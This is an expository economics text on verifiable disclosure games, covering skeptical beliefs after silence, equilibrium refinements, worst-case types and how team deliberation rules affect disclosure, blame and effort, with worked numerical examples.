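The exception for events of probability zero is easiest to see under the richer rule. Suppose the managers of firms worth exactly 0.2 and 0.5 both say "the value is either 0.2 or 0.5", while all others prove their values. No one else could truthfully make that statement, and the two values together have probability zero, so the average value of firms described this way is undefined. Buyers could therefore believe that such a firm is worth 0.5 and pay that much. The manager of the firm worth 0.2 would then get 0.3 more than it is worth, and neither manager could gain by saying something else. An equilibrium can contain such exceptions, but they don't affect any average or any positive probability.

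Finally, the result is about sequential equilibria. Nash equilibrium is a weaker concept that only requires each side's plan to be best against the other's. Milgrom describes a Nash equilibrium in which the salesman reports nothing useful and the buyer plans to ignore every report and order the quantity that suits a product of average quality. The salesman can't gain by reporting more, because the buyer wouldn't respond, and the buyer loses nothing by ignoring reports that contain no information. In the running example, buyers would pay 0.5 for every firm, even one whose manager had proved that it was worth 0.9. Milgrom calls such equilibria "unnatural", since a buyer who held the proof would want to act on it.

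## What the observer must believe after silence

The averaging proof rules out every equilibrium in which the player stays silent with positive probability, but it doesn't show that an equilibrium exists. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) treats existence and uniqueness separately. Full disclosure is an equilibrium if the observer assumes the worst about anyone who conceals, so that no one gains by concealing. It is the only equilibrium if every group that stays silent has a member who would gain by disclosing.

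### The only belief that works

Suppose every manager in the running example proves the firm's value. Silence is then off-path, and Bayes' rule can't determine s, the buyers' belief after silence, because that would require dividing by zero. The only restriction on s is that it lies between 0 and 1.

The manager's incentives determine s. If buyers paid 0.1 for a silent firm, managers of firms worth less than 0.1 would stay silent. Silent firms would then be worth 0.05 on average, so buyers would be wrong to believe they were worth 0.1. The threshold argument rules out every other s above 0 in the same way, which leaves only s = 0. At that price no manager gains by staying silent, because no firm is worth less than 0, so full disclosure is an equilibrium.

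For any continuous distribution with a lowest possible outcome a, the same argument gives s = a. Because s is an average, it can equal a only if the observer is certain that the outcome is a. This certainty is called the *skeptical belief*. If the observer were less skeptical, some players would have a reason to stay silent.

### Why the observer has to respond to proof

In the Nash equilibrium that Milgrom called unnatural, buyers pay 0.5 for every firm and ignore any proof. Sequential equilibrium rules this out because buyers must respond optimally to every report the manager could make, including those he does not plan to make. If he proved that his firm was worth 0.9, buyers would have to believe it and pay 0.9, so he would gain 0.4 by showing the evidence.

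Both equilibria depend on how buyers would respond to an event that never occurs. In the Nash equilibrium, nobody offers proof, but if someone did, it would settle what buyers believe about the value, whatever anyone's strategy. In the full disclosure equilibrium, nobody stays silent. Silence is consistent with every value, so buyers would have to work out who would want to stay silent.

Kreps and Wilson's original definition of sequential equilibrium starts from strategies in which every possible action has positive probability, as if people sometimes made mistakes. Bayes' rule then applies everywhere, and the equilibrium beliefs are the limit as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, point out that no strategy can give every action positive probability when there is a continuum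 of actions, so the definition can't be applied. They offer a definition for some infinite games, but it excludes those in which one player exactly observes another's choice from a continuum, as Milgrom's buyer observes the salesman's report.

Disclosure theorists usually work with a simpler definition of equilibrium. Milgrom's conditions don't involve mistakes. Ali and colleagues use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which both sides act optimally, beliefs follow Bayes' rule where it applies, and no belief contradicts the evidence. The derivation of s = 0 uses only these requirements, so it doesn't depend on how one extends Kreps and Wilson's definition to infinite games.

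### Is the belief arbitrary?

One might object that buyers have no reason to think a silent firm is worthless. Silence has probability zero in equilibrium, so no observed frequency could confirm or refute their belief about it. A silent manager may have forgotten to send the report, and if all managers are equally likely to forget, a silent firm is worth 0.5 on average.

If buyers paid 0.5 for a silent firm, managers of firms worth less than that would stay silent on purpose. Suppose one manager in a hundred forgets to disclose, regardless of the firm's value. In equilibrium, buyers pay about 0.09 for a silent firm, and managers of firms worth less than that deliberately stay silent. They outnumber the forgetful managers by nine to one. If only one manager in ten thousand forgets, the price is about 0.01. Silence has positive probability in both cases, so Bayes' rule determines the price,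 which approaches 0 as forgetting becomes rarer.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove a more general version. In their model, the sender may have no information, and the equilibrium approaches full disclosure as the probability of this goes to zero. Their result covers a range of sender preferences, including always wanting the highest possible action.

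The rounds of unraveling lead to the same limit, and the belief in each round is the average outcome of a silent group that has positive probability. But the rounds support the skeptical belief less strongly than the games with forgetful managers do, because each of those games has an equilibrium and none of the rounds is an equilibrium.

Requiring beliefs to be the limit of rare mistakes doesn't by itself select the skeptical belief. In the example of the firm with five equally likely values from 0 to 4, if every manager is equally likely to stay silent by mistake, a silent firm is worth 2 on average, however rare the mistakes are. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) justifies skepticism with unequal mistakes. The worst type makes the mistake with probability 1/k and every other type with probability 1/k². In the example, a silent firm is then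 worth about 0.1 on average when k = 100, and this average falls to 0 as k grows without limit. This pattern is plausible here because, when buyers pay 0 for a silent firm, a manager who stays silent loses nothing if the firm is worthless but loses 4 if it is worth 4.

The stricter concept in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) avoids choosing among patterns of mistakes by requiring that the strategies remain a sequential equilibrium under every belief system that some pattern of rare mistakes could produce. Full disclosure fails this test if all five managers prove their values, because 0 would be the wrong price for a silent firm if their mistakes were equally likely. But it passes if the manager of the worthless firm stays silent and the others disclose, because silence then occurs one time in five and Bayes' rule gives a price of 0 whatever the pattern of mistakes.

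With continuous outcomes, the manager of a firm worth exactly 0 can also be the only one who stays silent, though silence still has probability zero. Milgrom's definition covers this case because it requires the buyer's conclusion to match the salesman's plan even when the plan uses a report for only one value of the data. Buyers must therefore conclude from silence that the firm is worth 0.

In other games, the objection is much stronger. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes a centrist incumbent who cares only about winning and knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. An incumbent who reveals the answer loses office, while one who stays silent wins unless the voter takes silence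 as strong evidence for one particular challenger.

The game has equilibria in which the voter attributes silence to one type of incumbent and so learns the answer. But both types have the same reason to stay silent, so nothing justifies that inference. Standard refinements don't help, because they rule out types with less reason to deviate. Gieczewski and Titova instead let a group of types announce a joint deviation, and they reject an equilibrium if everyone in the group would gain once the observer understood who was in it. In this example, the only equilibrium that survives is the one in which both types stay silent.

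Full disclosure passes the same test when the firm has five possible values. If a group of managers announced that they would stay silent, buyers would pay the average value of their firms. The manager with the best firm in the group can't gain from that. Skepticism is much less arbitrary here than in the election, because players with different outcomes have different reasons to stay silent.

Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, finds a further reason for skepticism when the sender also secretly chooses what to learn. If the receiver read a vague message charitably, the sender could make it mean something worse without being detected. To deter this in equilibrium, the receiver must be maximally skeptical.

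### Outcomes with no lower bound

The skeptical belief requires a worst possible outcome. Suppose a firm's buyer takes on its debts, and the firm's value follows a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, so losses can be arbitrarily large. If buyers valued a silent firm at 0, managers of firms with negative values would stay silent, and those firms are worth about −0.8 on average. If buyers lowered their belief to −0.8, the average silent firm would be worth about −1.4. If they lowered it again to −1.4, the average would fall to about −1.8.

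No finite belief b about the average value of silent firms can be correct, because some firms are worth less than b, their managers stay silent, and the average value of those firms is below b. The averaging proof still holds, since the distribution has a finite average, but the game has no equilibrium with a finite price for silent firms.

Hummel and colleagues prove this for a wider class of preferences. If outcomes have no lower bound and the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does whenever the outcome is low enough, full disclosure is never an equilibrium. If outcomes are bounded and the sender and receiver never agree on the best action, full disclosure is the only equilibrium in the same model.

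Full disclosure fails to be an equilibrium only because of outcomes that practically never occur. If the distribution stopped at −10, full disclosure would be an equilibrium with a belief of −10 after silence, yet the change would affect fewer than one firm in 10²³. A bound of −100 would also work, with a belief of −100. Buyers' belief after silence is very sensitive to the bound, but in equilibrium no one ever pays a price based on that belief.

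The full-disclosure equilibrium requires the lower bound to be a possible outcome. Suppose a firm can be worth any amount between 0 and 1 but never exactly 0. Buyers would have to believe that a silent firm is worth 0 on average, which is impossible when every possible value is positive. Adding 0 as a possible value, with probability zero, restores the equilibrium.

In a footnote, Milgrom gives the corresponding condition for data. If some closed set of data has no least favorable conclusion, no sequential equilibrium exists. This can happen even when quality has a minimum. Suppose a product is equally likely to have quality 0 or 1, and a test reading equals the quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. A reading of −5 implies a 0.4% chance that the quality is 1. Lower readings imply smaller chances, but never zero. A salesman with a low enough reading therefore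 prefers silence, whatever positive quality the buyer expects after it.

Milgrom's sufficient condition for existence is that the density of the data at each quality is continuous and has *compact support*, meaning that the possible data form a closed and bounded set. A continuous function on such a set has a lowest value, so there is a worst reading. In a variant of the model where the buyer can absorb only a few observations, Milgrom instead ensures existence by adding minus infinity to the possible readings.

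### Vague statements

Under Grossman's richer rule, the observer needs a belief after every vague statement as well as after silence. Grossman's buyers assume the worst quality that the statement allows. This supports full disclosure even with continuous outcomes, provided that each statement allows a lowest value. The statement "the firm is worth more than 0.3" doesn't. If buyers paid 0.31 after hearing it, managers of firms worth between 0.3 and 0.31 would say it. Milgrom avoids this problem by allowing only closed sets, so a manager would have to say "at least 0.3" instead.

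### When the worst case isn't the lowest outcome

Some senders don't want to seem as good as possible. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended Milgrom's result to senders whose ideal action depends on what they know. The skeptical belief then needs a more general definition, because the lowest outcome may no longer be the one that senders least want the receiver to believe.

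Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, illustrates this with a doctor who diagnoses a patient before the patient decides on surgery. Both want more surgery for a worse condition, but the doctor wants less than the patient when the condition is mild and more when it is severe. Let the severity t range from 0 to 1. Suppose the patient wants an amount t of surgery, the doctor wants 2t − 0.5, and each dislikes any departure from their own ideal. They agree when t is 0.5.

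If the doctor says nothing, the patient should assume a severity of 0.5. When the true severity is 0.7, the doctor wants the patient to believe it is 0.9, but the patient will believe 0.7 if the doctor discloses and 0.5 if the doctor stays silent. When the true severity is 0.3, the doctor wants the patient to believe it is 0.1, but the patient will believe 0.3 after disclosure and 0.5 after silence. Silence is worse for the doctor in both cases because it leaves the patient's belief further from the one the doctor wants, although that belief is in the middle of the range.

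Hagenbach and colleagues give a general method for finding such a belief. They call a player with a given piece of private information a *type*. One type wants to masquerade as another if it would gain from being mistaken for the other. A *worst-case type* for a set of types is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. For firms, this is the least valuable type, and for the doctor, the type whose patient has a severity of 0.5.

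Their main theorem covers games in which several players may disclose evidence before they act. It concerns equilibria in which the others attribute any deviation to a single type and then act as they would if they knew that type. Such an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if two conditions hold for each player:

1. Every set of types that some message can prove has a worst-case type.
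2. Each type has its own message, which proves a set for which that type is a worst case.

The first condition lets the others punish vague messages, and the second gives every type a safe way to reveal itself. Exact proof satisfies the second condition, and so does Grossman's "at least six apples" label, because the worst box that fits the label has exactly six.

With a finite number of types, every set has a worst-case type if and only if there is no cycle in who wants to masquerade as whom. If a set has no worst-case type, each member has another member who wants to masquerade as it, and following these wishes backwards through a finite set eventually leads back to a type already visited. With infinitely many types, Hagenbach and colleagues also assume that the provable sets are closed and bounded and that payoffs satisfy a continuity condition. They need more than the absence of cycles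 because, if types are normally distributed and everyone wants to seem better, there is no cycle but also no worst type.

Circles are also impossible under *single-crossing differences*, the condition that if one type gains from seeming higher, every higher type gains from the same change. If a low type wants to pass for a high one, the high type also prefers being seen as high to being seen as low, so the two can't both want to trade places. Hagenbach and colleagues extend this argument to longer circles.

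Uniqueness requires more than these existence conditions. According to Mathis's summary of Seidmann and Winter's result, it is enough that both sides' ideal actions rise strictly with the sender's type and that the sender's ideal is either always above the receiver's, always below it, or below it for low types and above it for high types, as with the doctor. Mathis extends the result to senders who can prove only part of what they know.

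The opposite pattern can allow silence. Suppose the doctor wanted 0.3 + 0.4t and all severities were equally likely. A silent doctor would get 0.5 from a patient who learned nothing from the silence. At a severity of 0.7, the doctor wants 0.58, which is closer to 0.5 than to the 0.7 that disclosure would bring. The doctor also prefers silence at every other severity except 0.5, where silence and disclosure give the same result. Complete silence is therefore an equilibrium, and so is full disclosure if the patient responds to silence by assuming a severity of 0. Hummel and colleagues call such a sender *conservative* and prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the sender is not conservative.

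Full disclosure can also survive without a worst-case type if the observer is unsure which type is silent. In an example from Hagenbach and colleagues, an adviser has evidence favoring policy A or policy B and secretly prefers one of the two. An adviser who wants A but has evidence for B would like to pass for one who wants B but has evidence for A, and vice versa, so neither is a worst-case type. But if silence leads the decision maker to think the two policies are equally likely to be right, they may keep the status quo. Doing so is rational if they like the status quo at least as much as a random choice between the two policies, and it deters silence if advisers like the status quo even less than the policy they oppose.

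## Who can disclose alone: one player, several players and teams

In the games so far, the player who held the evidence could also show it. When a group holds the evidence, its members may disagree about whether to show it, and a member who wants to disclose may need the others' consent.

US Senate committees have had different rules about who can disclose information. Under the 2017–18 rules, which Onuchic and Ramos quote, either the chairman or the vice-chairman of the ethics committee could decide to release a report. The commerce committee required both its chairman and its ranking minority member to agree before anyone broadcast a hearing. The committee on aging printed its findings only if a majority approved.

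### One outcome with a value for each member

Suppose an engineer and a marketer develop a product that is technically impressive but badly packaged. Launching it would make the engineer look good and the marketer look bad. In Onuchic and Ramos's model, a team's outcome is therefore a list of values, one for each member, and the evidence proves the whole list at once.

Member i's value is x_i, and the observer's belief about that value after silence is s_i. Member i earns x_i if the team shows the outcome and s_i if it stays silent. Each member therefore compares x_i with s_i, as a single player would, but the team may not do what that member prefers.

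Every team member sees the outcome and votes to disclose or conceal it. A *deliberation rule* then gives the probability of disclosure for each set of members who vote to disclose. Onuchic and Ramos assume that the team follows any unanimous vote, and that an extra vote to disclose never makes disclosure less likely.

A member *can disclose alone* if that member's vote guarantees disclosure. Under the *unilateral rule*, every member can disclose alone, as in the ethics committee. Under the *consensual rule*, the team discloses only if everyone votes for it. A team may also have a leader whose vote it always follows.

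In equilibrium, members must vote as if their own vote decided the matter. They vote to disclose when x_i is above s_i and to conceal when it is below. This requirement rules out equilibria in which votes mean very little. Under the consensual rule, for example, if the marketer always votes to conceal, the engineer's vote makes no difference, so the engineer could vote to conceal even a superb product.

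A member for whom x_i equals s_i is indifferent and may vote either way or randomize, but that vote can't depend on the other members' values. Such ties have probability zero with continuous outcomes, but they matter a great deal with finite outcomes.

### Finite outcomes

Theorem 1 covers outcomes with finitely many values. It assumes that each member has at least two possible values and that every combination of the members' values has positive probability. The December 2023 version of the paper states it member by member:

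1. Under any deliberation rule, there is a full disclosure equilibrium in which the observer assumes the worst about every member after silence.
2. If a member can disclose alone, the observer assumes the worst about that member in every equilibrium without full disclosure.
3. If some members can't disclose alone, there is an equilibrium without full disclosure in which the observer doesn't assume the worst about any of them.

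With finite outcomes, full disclosure is the only possibility if and only if *every* member can disclose alone. In that case, silence can have positive probability only when all members have their worst values, so the observer can infer the whole outcome from silence.

The first two statements hold for the same reasons as with a single player. Nobody loses by disclosing if the observer assumes the worst. A member who can disclose alone never lets the team hide a value above s_i, so the hidden values can average s_i only if s_i is the worst value.

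For the third statement, Onuchic and Ramos consider voting plans in which every member votes to conceal their own worst value. The team then stays silent when everyone has their worst value, so silence has positive probability and Bayes' rule gives a belief about each member. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of beliefs leads to votes that make those beliefs correct. If member i can't disclose alone and all the others have their worst values, the team may stay silent however good x_i is, which keeps s_i above the worst value.

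For example, suppose the engineer leads the team, and each member's value is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The engineer votes to disclose when their own value is 1 and to conceal when it is 0, so the team is silent half the time. The observer infers from silence that the engineer's value is 0 but learns nothing about the marketer's, so s_1 = 0 and s_2 = 0.5. When the team is silent, a marketer with a value of 1 would gain 0.5 from disclosure but can't force it.

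This equilibrium exists only because an engineer with a value of 0, who earns 0 whether or not they disclose, chooses not to. If indifferent leaders always disclosed, as some authors assume for single firms, the marketer's values would be revealed too. They would also be revealed if the engineer cared even slightly about the marketer's payoff. An engineer with a value of 0 would then disclose whenever the marketer's value was 1, so silence would mean that both values were 0.

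### Continuous outcomes

The May 2023 version of the paper also covers continuously distributed outcomes. By Theorem 4, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome in this case if *at least one* member can disclose alone. The paper offers the proof only on request, but the averaging proof for a single player is easy to adapt.

Suppose member 1 can disclose alone and silence has positive probability. Member 1 will disclose any outcome with x_1 above s_1, the average of x_1 over the hidden outcomes. No hidden value of x_1 is then above the average, so almost all of them must equal it, as in the single-player proof. That is impossible if no single value of x_1 has positive probability, so silence must have probability zero.

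The proof doesn't use the other members' preferences. Member 1 shows the evidence even if the others want to hide the outcome and the observer would think well of them if the team stayed silent. Since the evidence proves the whole list, the observer learns everyone's value.

The proof also does not need the requirement that members vote as if their votes were decisive, because if the team would otherwise stay silent, the vote of a member who can disclose alone is decisive.

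The two theorems differ because of how likely the member who can disclose alone is to have the worst possible value. In the finite example, the engineer's value is 0 half the time, and the engineer can then stay silent whatever the marketer's value is. If the engineer's value is continuously distributed, it equals its worst value with probability zero, so the marketer's value cannot stay hidden this way.

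Member 1's own value must therefore have no atom. It isn't enough for the joint outcome to have none. Suppose the engineer's value is still 0 or 1, but the marketer's is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then no single pair of values has positive probability, but the engineer can still conceal every outcome in which their own value is 0. The team is again silent half the time, and s_2 is again 0.5.

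If we swap the two distributions, so that the leading engineer's value is spread evenly and the marketer's is 0 or 1, disclosure is full. The engineer shows the evidence with probability one even though the marketer's value has two atoms.

The later material covers continuous outcomes much less. Onuchic and Ramos's April 2024 slides cover only finite outcomes. According to a footnote in the December version, the restriction on indifferent members' votes would be unnecessary with continuous outcomes.

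### Three rules for two members

Suppose now that both members' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of each other.

**Either member can disclose.** If both use the threshold t, the team is silent only when both values are below t, so the engineer's hidden values average t/2. In equilibrium this average must equal t, so t = 0 and the team shows the evidence with probability one. Skepticism about the engineer alone would be enough to make the engineer disclose everything.

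**Only the engineer can disclose.** If the engineer leads the team, the marketer's vote has no effect. The team is silent when the engineer's value is below t, and these values again average t/2, so t is again 0. The engineer therefore also discloses the marketer's values, including those the marketer would rather hide. A marketer with a value of 0.1 earns 0.1, even if the observer would have assumed 0.5 after silence.

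**If both must agree to disclose**, the team hides every outcome in which either the engineer's value or the marketer's is below the common threshold t.

The engineer's hidden values average exactly t if those below t and those above t balance. The engineer's value is below t with probability t, and such values fall short of t by t/2 on average. It is above t while the marketer's is below t with probability (1 − t)t, and such values exceed t by (1 − t)/2 on average. So

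t × t/2 = (1 − t)t × (1 − t)/2.

For t above 0, this reduces to t = (1 − t)², or t² − 3t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The team discloses only if both values are above t, which has probability (1 − t)², so it stays silent about 62% of the time.

Unraveling begins under this rule but stops short of full disclosure. If the team were always silent, the observer would believe that each member's value was 0.5, and each member would vote to disclose if their own value was higher. The belief after silence would then fall to 0.42, 0.39 and 0.385 over the next three rounds and level off just above 0.38. With a single player, each round halves the threshold, so it falls toward 0.

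The difference is that the observer can't tell who blocked disclosure. After silence, there is a 62% chance that the engineer's value is below the threshold and a 38% chance that the engineer wanted to disclose but the marketer blocked it. The engineer's value averages 0.69 in the blocked cases, which keeps the observer's estimate of it at 0.38. The same holds for the marketer.

An engineer with a value of 0.9 therefore loses 0.52 whenever the marketer's value is below 0.38. A member whose colleague has used a veto looks to the observer much like a player with no evidence to show.

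The two members may use different thresholds, but solving for each threshold separately gives the same answer. So the consensual rule has one equilibrium in which silence has positive probability, in addition to the full disclosure equilibrium that exists under every rule.

The same calculation for a team of n members who must all agree gives a threshold t that solves (1 − t)^(n+1) = 1 − 2t. For n = 1, the only solution is t = 0, as it should be for a single player.

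| Rule, with independent values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Belief after silence about each member | Probability of silence |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 0 | 0 |
| Two members, either can disclose | 0 | 0 |
| Two members, both must agree | 0.38 | 62% |
| Three members, two must agree | 0.29 | 21% |
| Three members, all must agree | 0.46 | 84% |
| Five members, all must agree | 0.49 | 97% |
| Ten members, all must agree | 0.50 | 99.9% |

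Where some silence is possible, the table shows the equilibrium in which everyone uses the same positive threshold. With ten vetoes, someone almost always has a reason to block disclosure. Silence therefore provides almost no information about any particular member, and the observer's belief stays close to 0.5, its value without any vote.

### Who gets the blame

Onuchic and Ramos use *blame* to mean the observer's low belief about a member after the team stays silent. They use it to measure how responsible the observer thinks that member is for the silence. Their main result on blame, Proposition 1, concerns small changes in the deliberation rule, starting from an equilibrium in which no member is indifferent.

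Every member's blame rises if the rule increases the power of all lone votes to disclose by the same proportion, and an individual member's blame rises if the rule makes that member's vote more decisive.

To see how this works with evenly spread values, suppose that when the two members disagree, the team discloses with probability d. The consensual rule is the case d = 0, and the unilateral rule is the case d = 1. Balancing the hidden values as before gives

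(1 − d)(1 − t)(1 − 2t) = t².

When d is one half, the threshold is exactly one third, and the team is silent one third of the time. When d is 0.9, the threshold is 0.21 and the team is silent 8% of the time. So a veto that fails nine times in ten still noticeably affects what the observer believes, though silence is fairly rare. The threshold reaches 0 only at d = 1.

In this example, giving one member some power to disclose alone moves the two beliefs in opposite directions. If the engineer's lone vote to disclose succeeds half the time and the marketer's never does, the belief after silence falls from 0.38 to about 0.31 for the engineer and rises to about 0.41 for the marketer. As the engineer's chance of success approaches one, the belief approaches 0 for the engineer and 0.5 for the marketer, and the probability of silence approaches zero.

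Under the unilateral rule with finite outcomes, however, silence can mean that every member has the worst possible value. Each member then gets the full blame, so blame isn't a fixed quantity that the members divide.

### When members' values are linked

A team can stay silent in equilibrium only if its members have a veto over disclosure and a reason to disagree. If their values are perfectly correlated, so that whatever is better for one is better for all, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome under any rule. Onuchic and Ramos note this before stating Theorem 1, whose assumptions exclude perfect correlation.

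If all members have identical values, they compare the same x with the same s and vote the same way, so the team behaves like one player. The argument also works if their values rise together at different rates. Suppose the engineer's value is x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the marketer's is x². If the team hides outcomes with x below c, the engineer wants to disclose when x is above c/2, and the marketer when x is above about 0.58c. Both would therefore disclose an outcome with x = 0.9c, so the team would not keep hiding the outcomes closest to c.

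Now suppose the members' interests are directly opposed, so that the marketer's value is 1 − x. After silence, the observer's beliefs about the two values add up to 1. So whenever one member's value is higher than the observer believes, the other's is lower.

Under the consensual rule, at least one member vetoes each outcome, apart from ties, so the team never discloses. Full disclosure would be an equilibrium under Theorem 1 but isn't one here, because the observer would have to assume the worst about both members at once, which is impossible when one member's worst outcome is the other's best. Onuchic and Ramos describe a related result by Francesco Squintani, in which evidence has to pass through a chain of intermediaries and communication breaks down unless all of them are biased in the same direction relative to the decision maker.

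If either member of a two-person team can disclose alone, directly opposed interests promote disclosure instead of blocking it. Whatever the observer believes after silence, one of the two members gains from disclosing the outcome, unless both are indifferent between disclosure and silence.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied rival players of this kind in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Each player can report to the observer without the others' consent, so Onuchic and Ramos treat this kind of competition as the benchmark corresponding to the unilateral rule.

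Take a lawsuit in which the damages x are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The plaintiff wants a high award and the defendant a low one, and each has a document that proves x. Suppose the judge naively draws no inference from silence and awards 0.5 whenever nobody produces the document. The plaintiff produces it when x is above 0.5, and the defendant produces it when x is below 0.5, so the judge still learns x with probability one.

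If only the plaintiff could disclose, the same judge would learn x only half the time. A second plaintiff with the same interests wouldn't help, because both would hide every value below 0.5. If the two sides have independent values and the judge assumes a value of 0.5 for any side that stays silent, both stay silent when both values are below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Competition helps in that case, but full disclosure still requires a skeptical judge.

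Milgrom and Roberts similarly found that an observer who is sophisticated and knows what the parties want may not need competition between them to get full disclosure. Competition can't generally be relied on to produce full disclosure when the observer is naive, but the observer needs much less sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

### Are the skeptical beliefs consistent with the rule?

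Under the consensual rule, full disclosure is an equilibrium only if the observer would assume the worst about both members if the team stayed silent, which never happens in that equilibrium. Onuchic and Ramos doubt that this belief is reasonable and propose a test.

Beliefs after silence are *consistent with deliberation* if they follow by Bayes' rule from some voting plan. Under that plan, each member's vote may depend only on that member's own value, and the team's rule must lead to silence with positive probability. The plan needn't be sensible for the members to follow.

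The skeptical beliefs fail this test when both members have a veto. Silence requires somebody to veto some outcome. If the engineer vetoes at a certain value, they do so whatever the marketer's value is. Silence would then sometimes hide good values for the marketer, so the observer can't be certain that the marketer's value is the worst. The same holds with the roles reversed.

The example with evenly spread values has the same problem. If each of the two members vetoed disclosure only when their own value was below 0.01, silence would be rare, but each member's hidden value would average about 0.25, because either member could have used the veto and the other's value would then average about 0.5. Unlike with a single player, the belief after silence doesn't approach the worst value as silence becomes rarer.

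If the engineer leads the team, the skeptical belief passes. When the engineer's plan is to conceal only the worst value, the observer assumes the worst about the engineer and an average value for the marketer. This belief gives the engineer no reason to conceal anything, which is enough for full disclosure.

By Theorem 2, a full disclosure equilibrium with consistent beliefs exists if and only if disclosing doesn't require more consensus than concealing. The formal definition compares groups that can force disclosure with smaller groups that can block it but can't force it. If the rule simply counts votes and k of n members must vote to disclose, then n − k + 1 votes are enough to conceal. The condition is then k ≤ n − k + 1, which means k can be at most (n + 1)/2.

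Corollary 1 of the May 2023 version states this special case with the inequality between the number of votes and half the team reversed. Corollary 3 of the December version corrects the direction, giving k ≤ n/2. This agrees with Theorem 2 when n is even but wrongly excludes a simple majority when n is odd.

Suppose an engineer, a marketer and a designer decide by majority whether their team discloses. Disclosing and concealing each take two votes, so neither requires more consensus. The designer always votes to disclose, while the engineer and the marketer each vote to conceal only their worst value. The team then stays silent only if the engineer and the marketer both have their worst values, so the observer assumes the worst about both. Given those beliefs, the engineer and the marketer are always willing to disclose, and their two votes are enough.

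Passing the test doesn't make full disclosure the only equilibrium, because the same majority rule has the equilibrium in the table above, in which the team is silent 21% of the time.

The test also depends heavily on the restriction that votes reflect only a member's own value. Members see the whole outcome, so an engineer could veto only the outcomes that are worst for both members. With finite outcomes, this plan would justify the skeptical beliefs even under the consensual rule. The restriction is natural for people who care only about their own reputation, but it adds an assumption about how the observer explains an event that was never supposed to happen.

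### Effects on effort

Partial disclosure gives the observer less information, but it can make the team work harder. Onuchic and Ramos add an earlier stage in which each member secretly decides whether to make a costly effort that improves the distribution of outcomes. They then ask which rules can sustain an equilibrium where every member makes the effort.

Suppose the others all make the effort. Member i is willing to do so as well if the cost is no greater than the sum of two terms:

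- the increase in the average of x_i that results from member i's effort;
- the probability of silence if member i shirks, multiplied by the difference between the true average of x_i in that case and the observer's belief s_i.

The second term arises because the observer can't see who shirked. The observer calculates s_i assuming that everyone made the effort, so a shirker may get too much or too little blame. Under full disclosure this term is zero.

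The effect of the disclosure rule depends on who benefits from the effort. Suppose a team has two members, whose values are independent and either 0 or 1. When both make the effort, each has a value of 1 with probability 0.8. Under the consensual rule, they disclose only if both values are 1, so they are silent 36% of the time. After silence, the observer believes that each member has a value of 1 with probability 0.44. Each member earns 0.8 on average, before the cost of effort.

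In the first case, effort benefits only the other member. If the engineer shirks, the marketer's chance of a high value falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the engineer's own chance stays at 0.8. Under the unilateral rule, the engineer loses nothing by shirking, so nobody makes a costly effort. Under the consensual rule, the marketer vetoes disclosure more often when the engineer shirks, so more of the engineer's high values go undisclosed. The engineer's average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.67, so the engineer is willing to make an effort that costs up to 0.13.

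If effort instead benefits only the person who makes it, shirking lowers the engineer's own chance of a high value from 0.8 to 0.5. Under the unilateral rule, the engineer loses the full 0.3. In the equilibrium with silence under the consensual rule, the engineer's payoff again falls only to 0.67, because silence hides part of the damage. The highest cost of effort the engineer would accept is therefore again 0.13, less than half the 0.3 under the unilateral rule.

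Onuchic and Ramos prove both comparisons for finite outcomes in general. When effort benefits only the person who makes it, the unilateral rule can sustain effort by everyone at any combination of costs where some other rule can. When effort benefits only the others, the consensual rule does strictly better than any rule that lets some member disclose alone. These results are Proposition 3 in the May 2023 version, and a stronger form is Proposition 2 in the December version.

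The advantage of the unilateral rule is limited, because the comparison requires only that members exert effort in *some* equilibrium. Full disclosure is an equilibrium under every rule in their model, so a consensual team that played it would give its members the same incentives. The unilateral rule is strictly better in the example only if we reject the full disclosure equilibrium under the consensual rule, as the test of consistency with deliberation does.

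Effort can also make the members' values move together, as when everyone works on a shared component. If this effect is strong enough, every rule under which no member can disclose alone does strictly better than the unilateral rule. When everyone makes the effort, a failure is usually shared, so the observer thinks poorly of each member after silence. Shirking weakens the link between the values, so a shirker's own value may be good when a colleague's is bad. If the colleague then vetoes disclosure, the observer still thinks poorly of the shirker.

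Onuchic and Ramos compare the unilateral rule to "radically transparent" companies, which hold individuals accountable for failures, and the consensual rule to the "blameless postmortem" common in technology firms. They suggest that the unilateral rule suits work that mainly benefits the person doing it, while the consensual rule suits work that mainly helps colleagues. They do not test this prediction, since a company's culture and the benefits of effort to colleagues are both hard to measure.

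## When evidence may be missing or costly to show

In a team, silence is hard to interpret because the observer can't tell who blocked disclosure. Silence from a single player is just as hard to interpret if the player may have nothing to show. Even when the observer knows the player has evidence, the player may stay silent because showing it costs too much.

### Players with nothing to show

A manager without evidence usually can't prove that they have none. Milgrom's own model rules out this problem by assumption. He suggested making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but didn't pursue the idea.

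In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, and in the version Jung and Kwon (1988) analyzed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, the market doesn't know whether a manager has information.

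Suppose a manager has no evidence with probability q, regardless of the firm's value. Managers without evidence have to stay silent. Those with evidence show it if the firm is worth more than s, the price of a firm whose manager stays silent, and otherwise pretend to have none.

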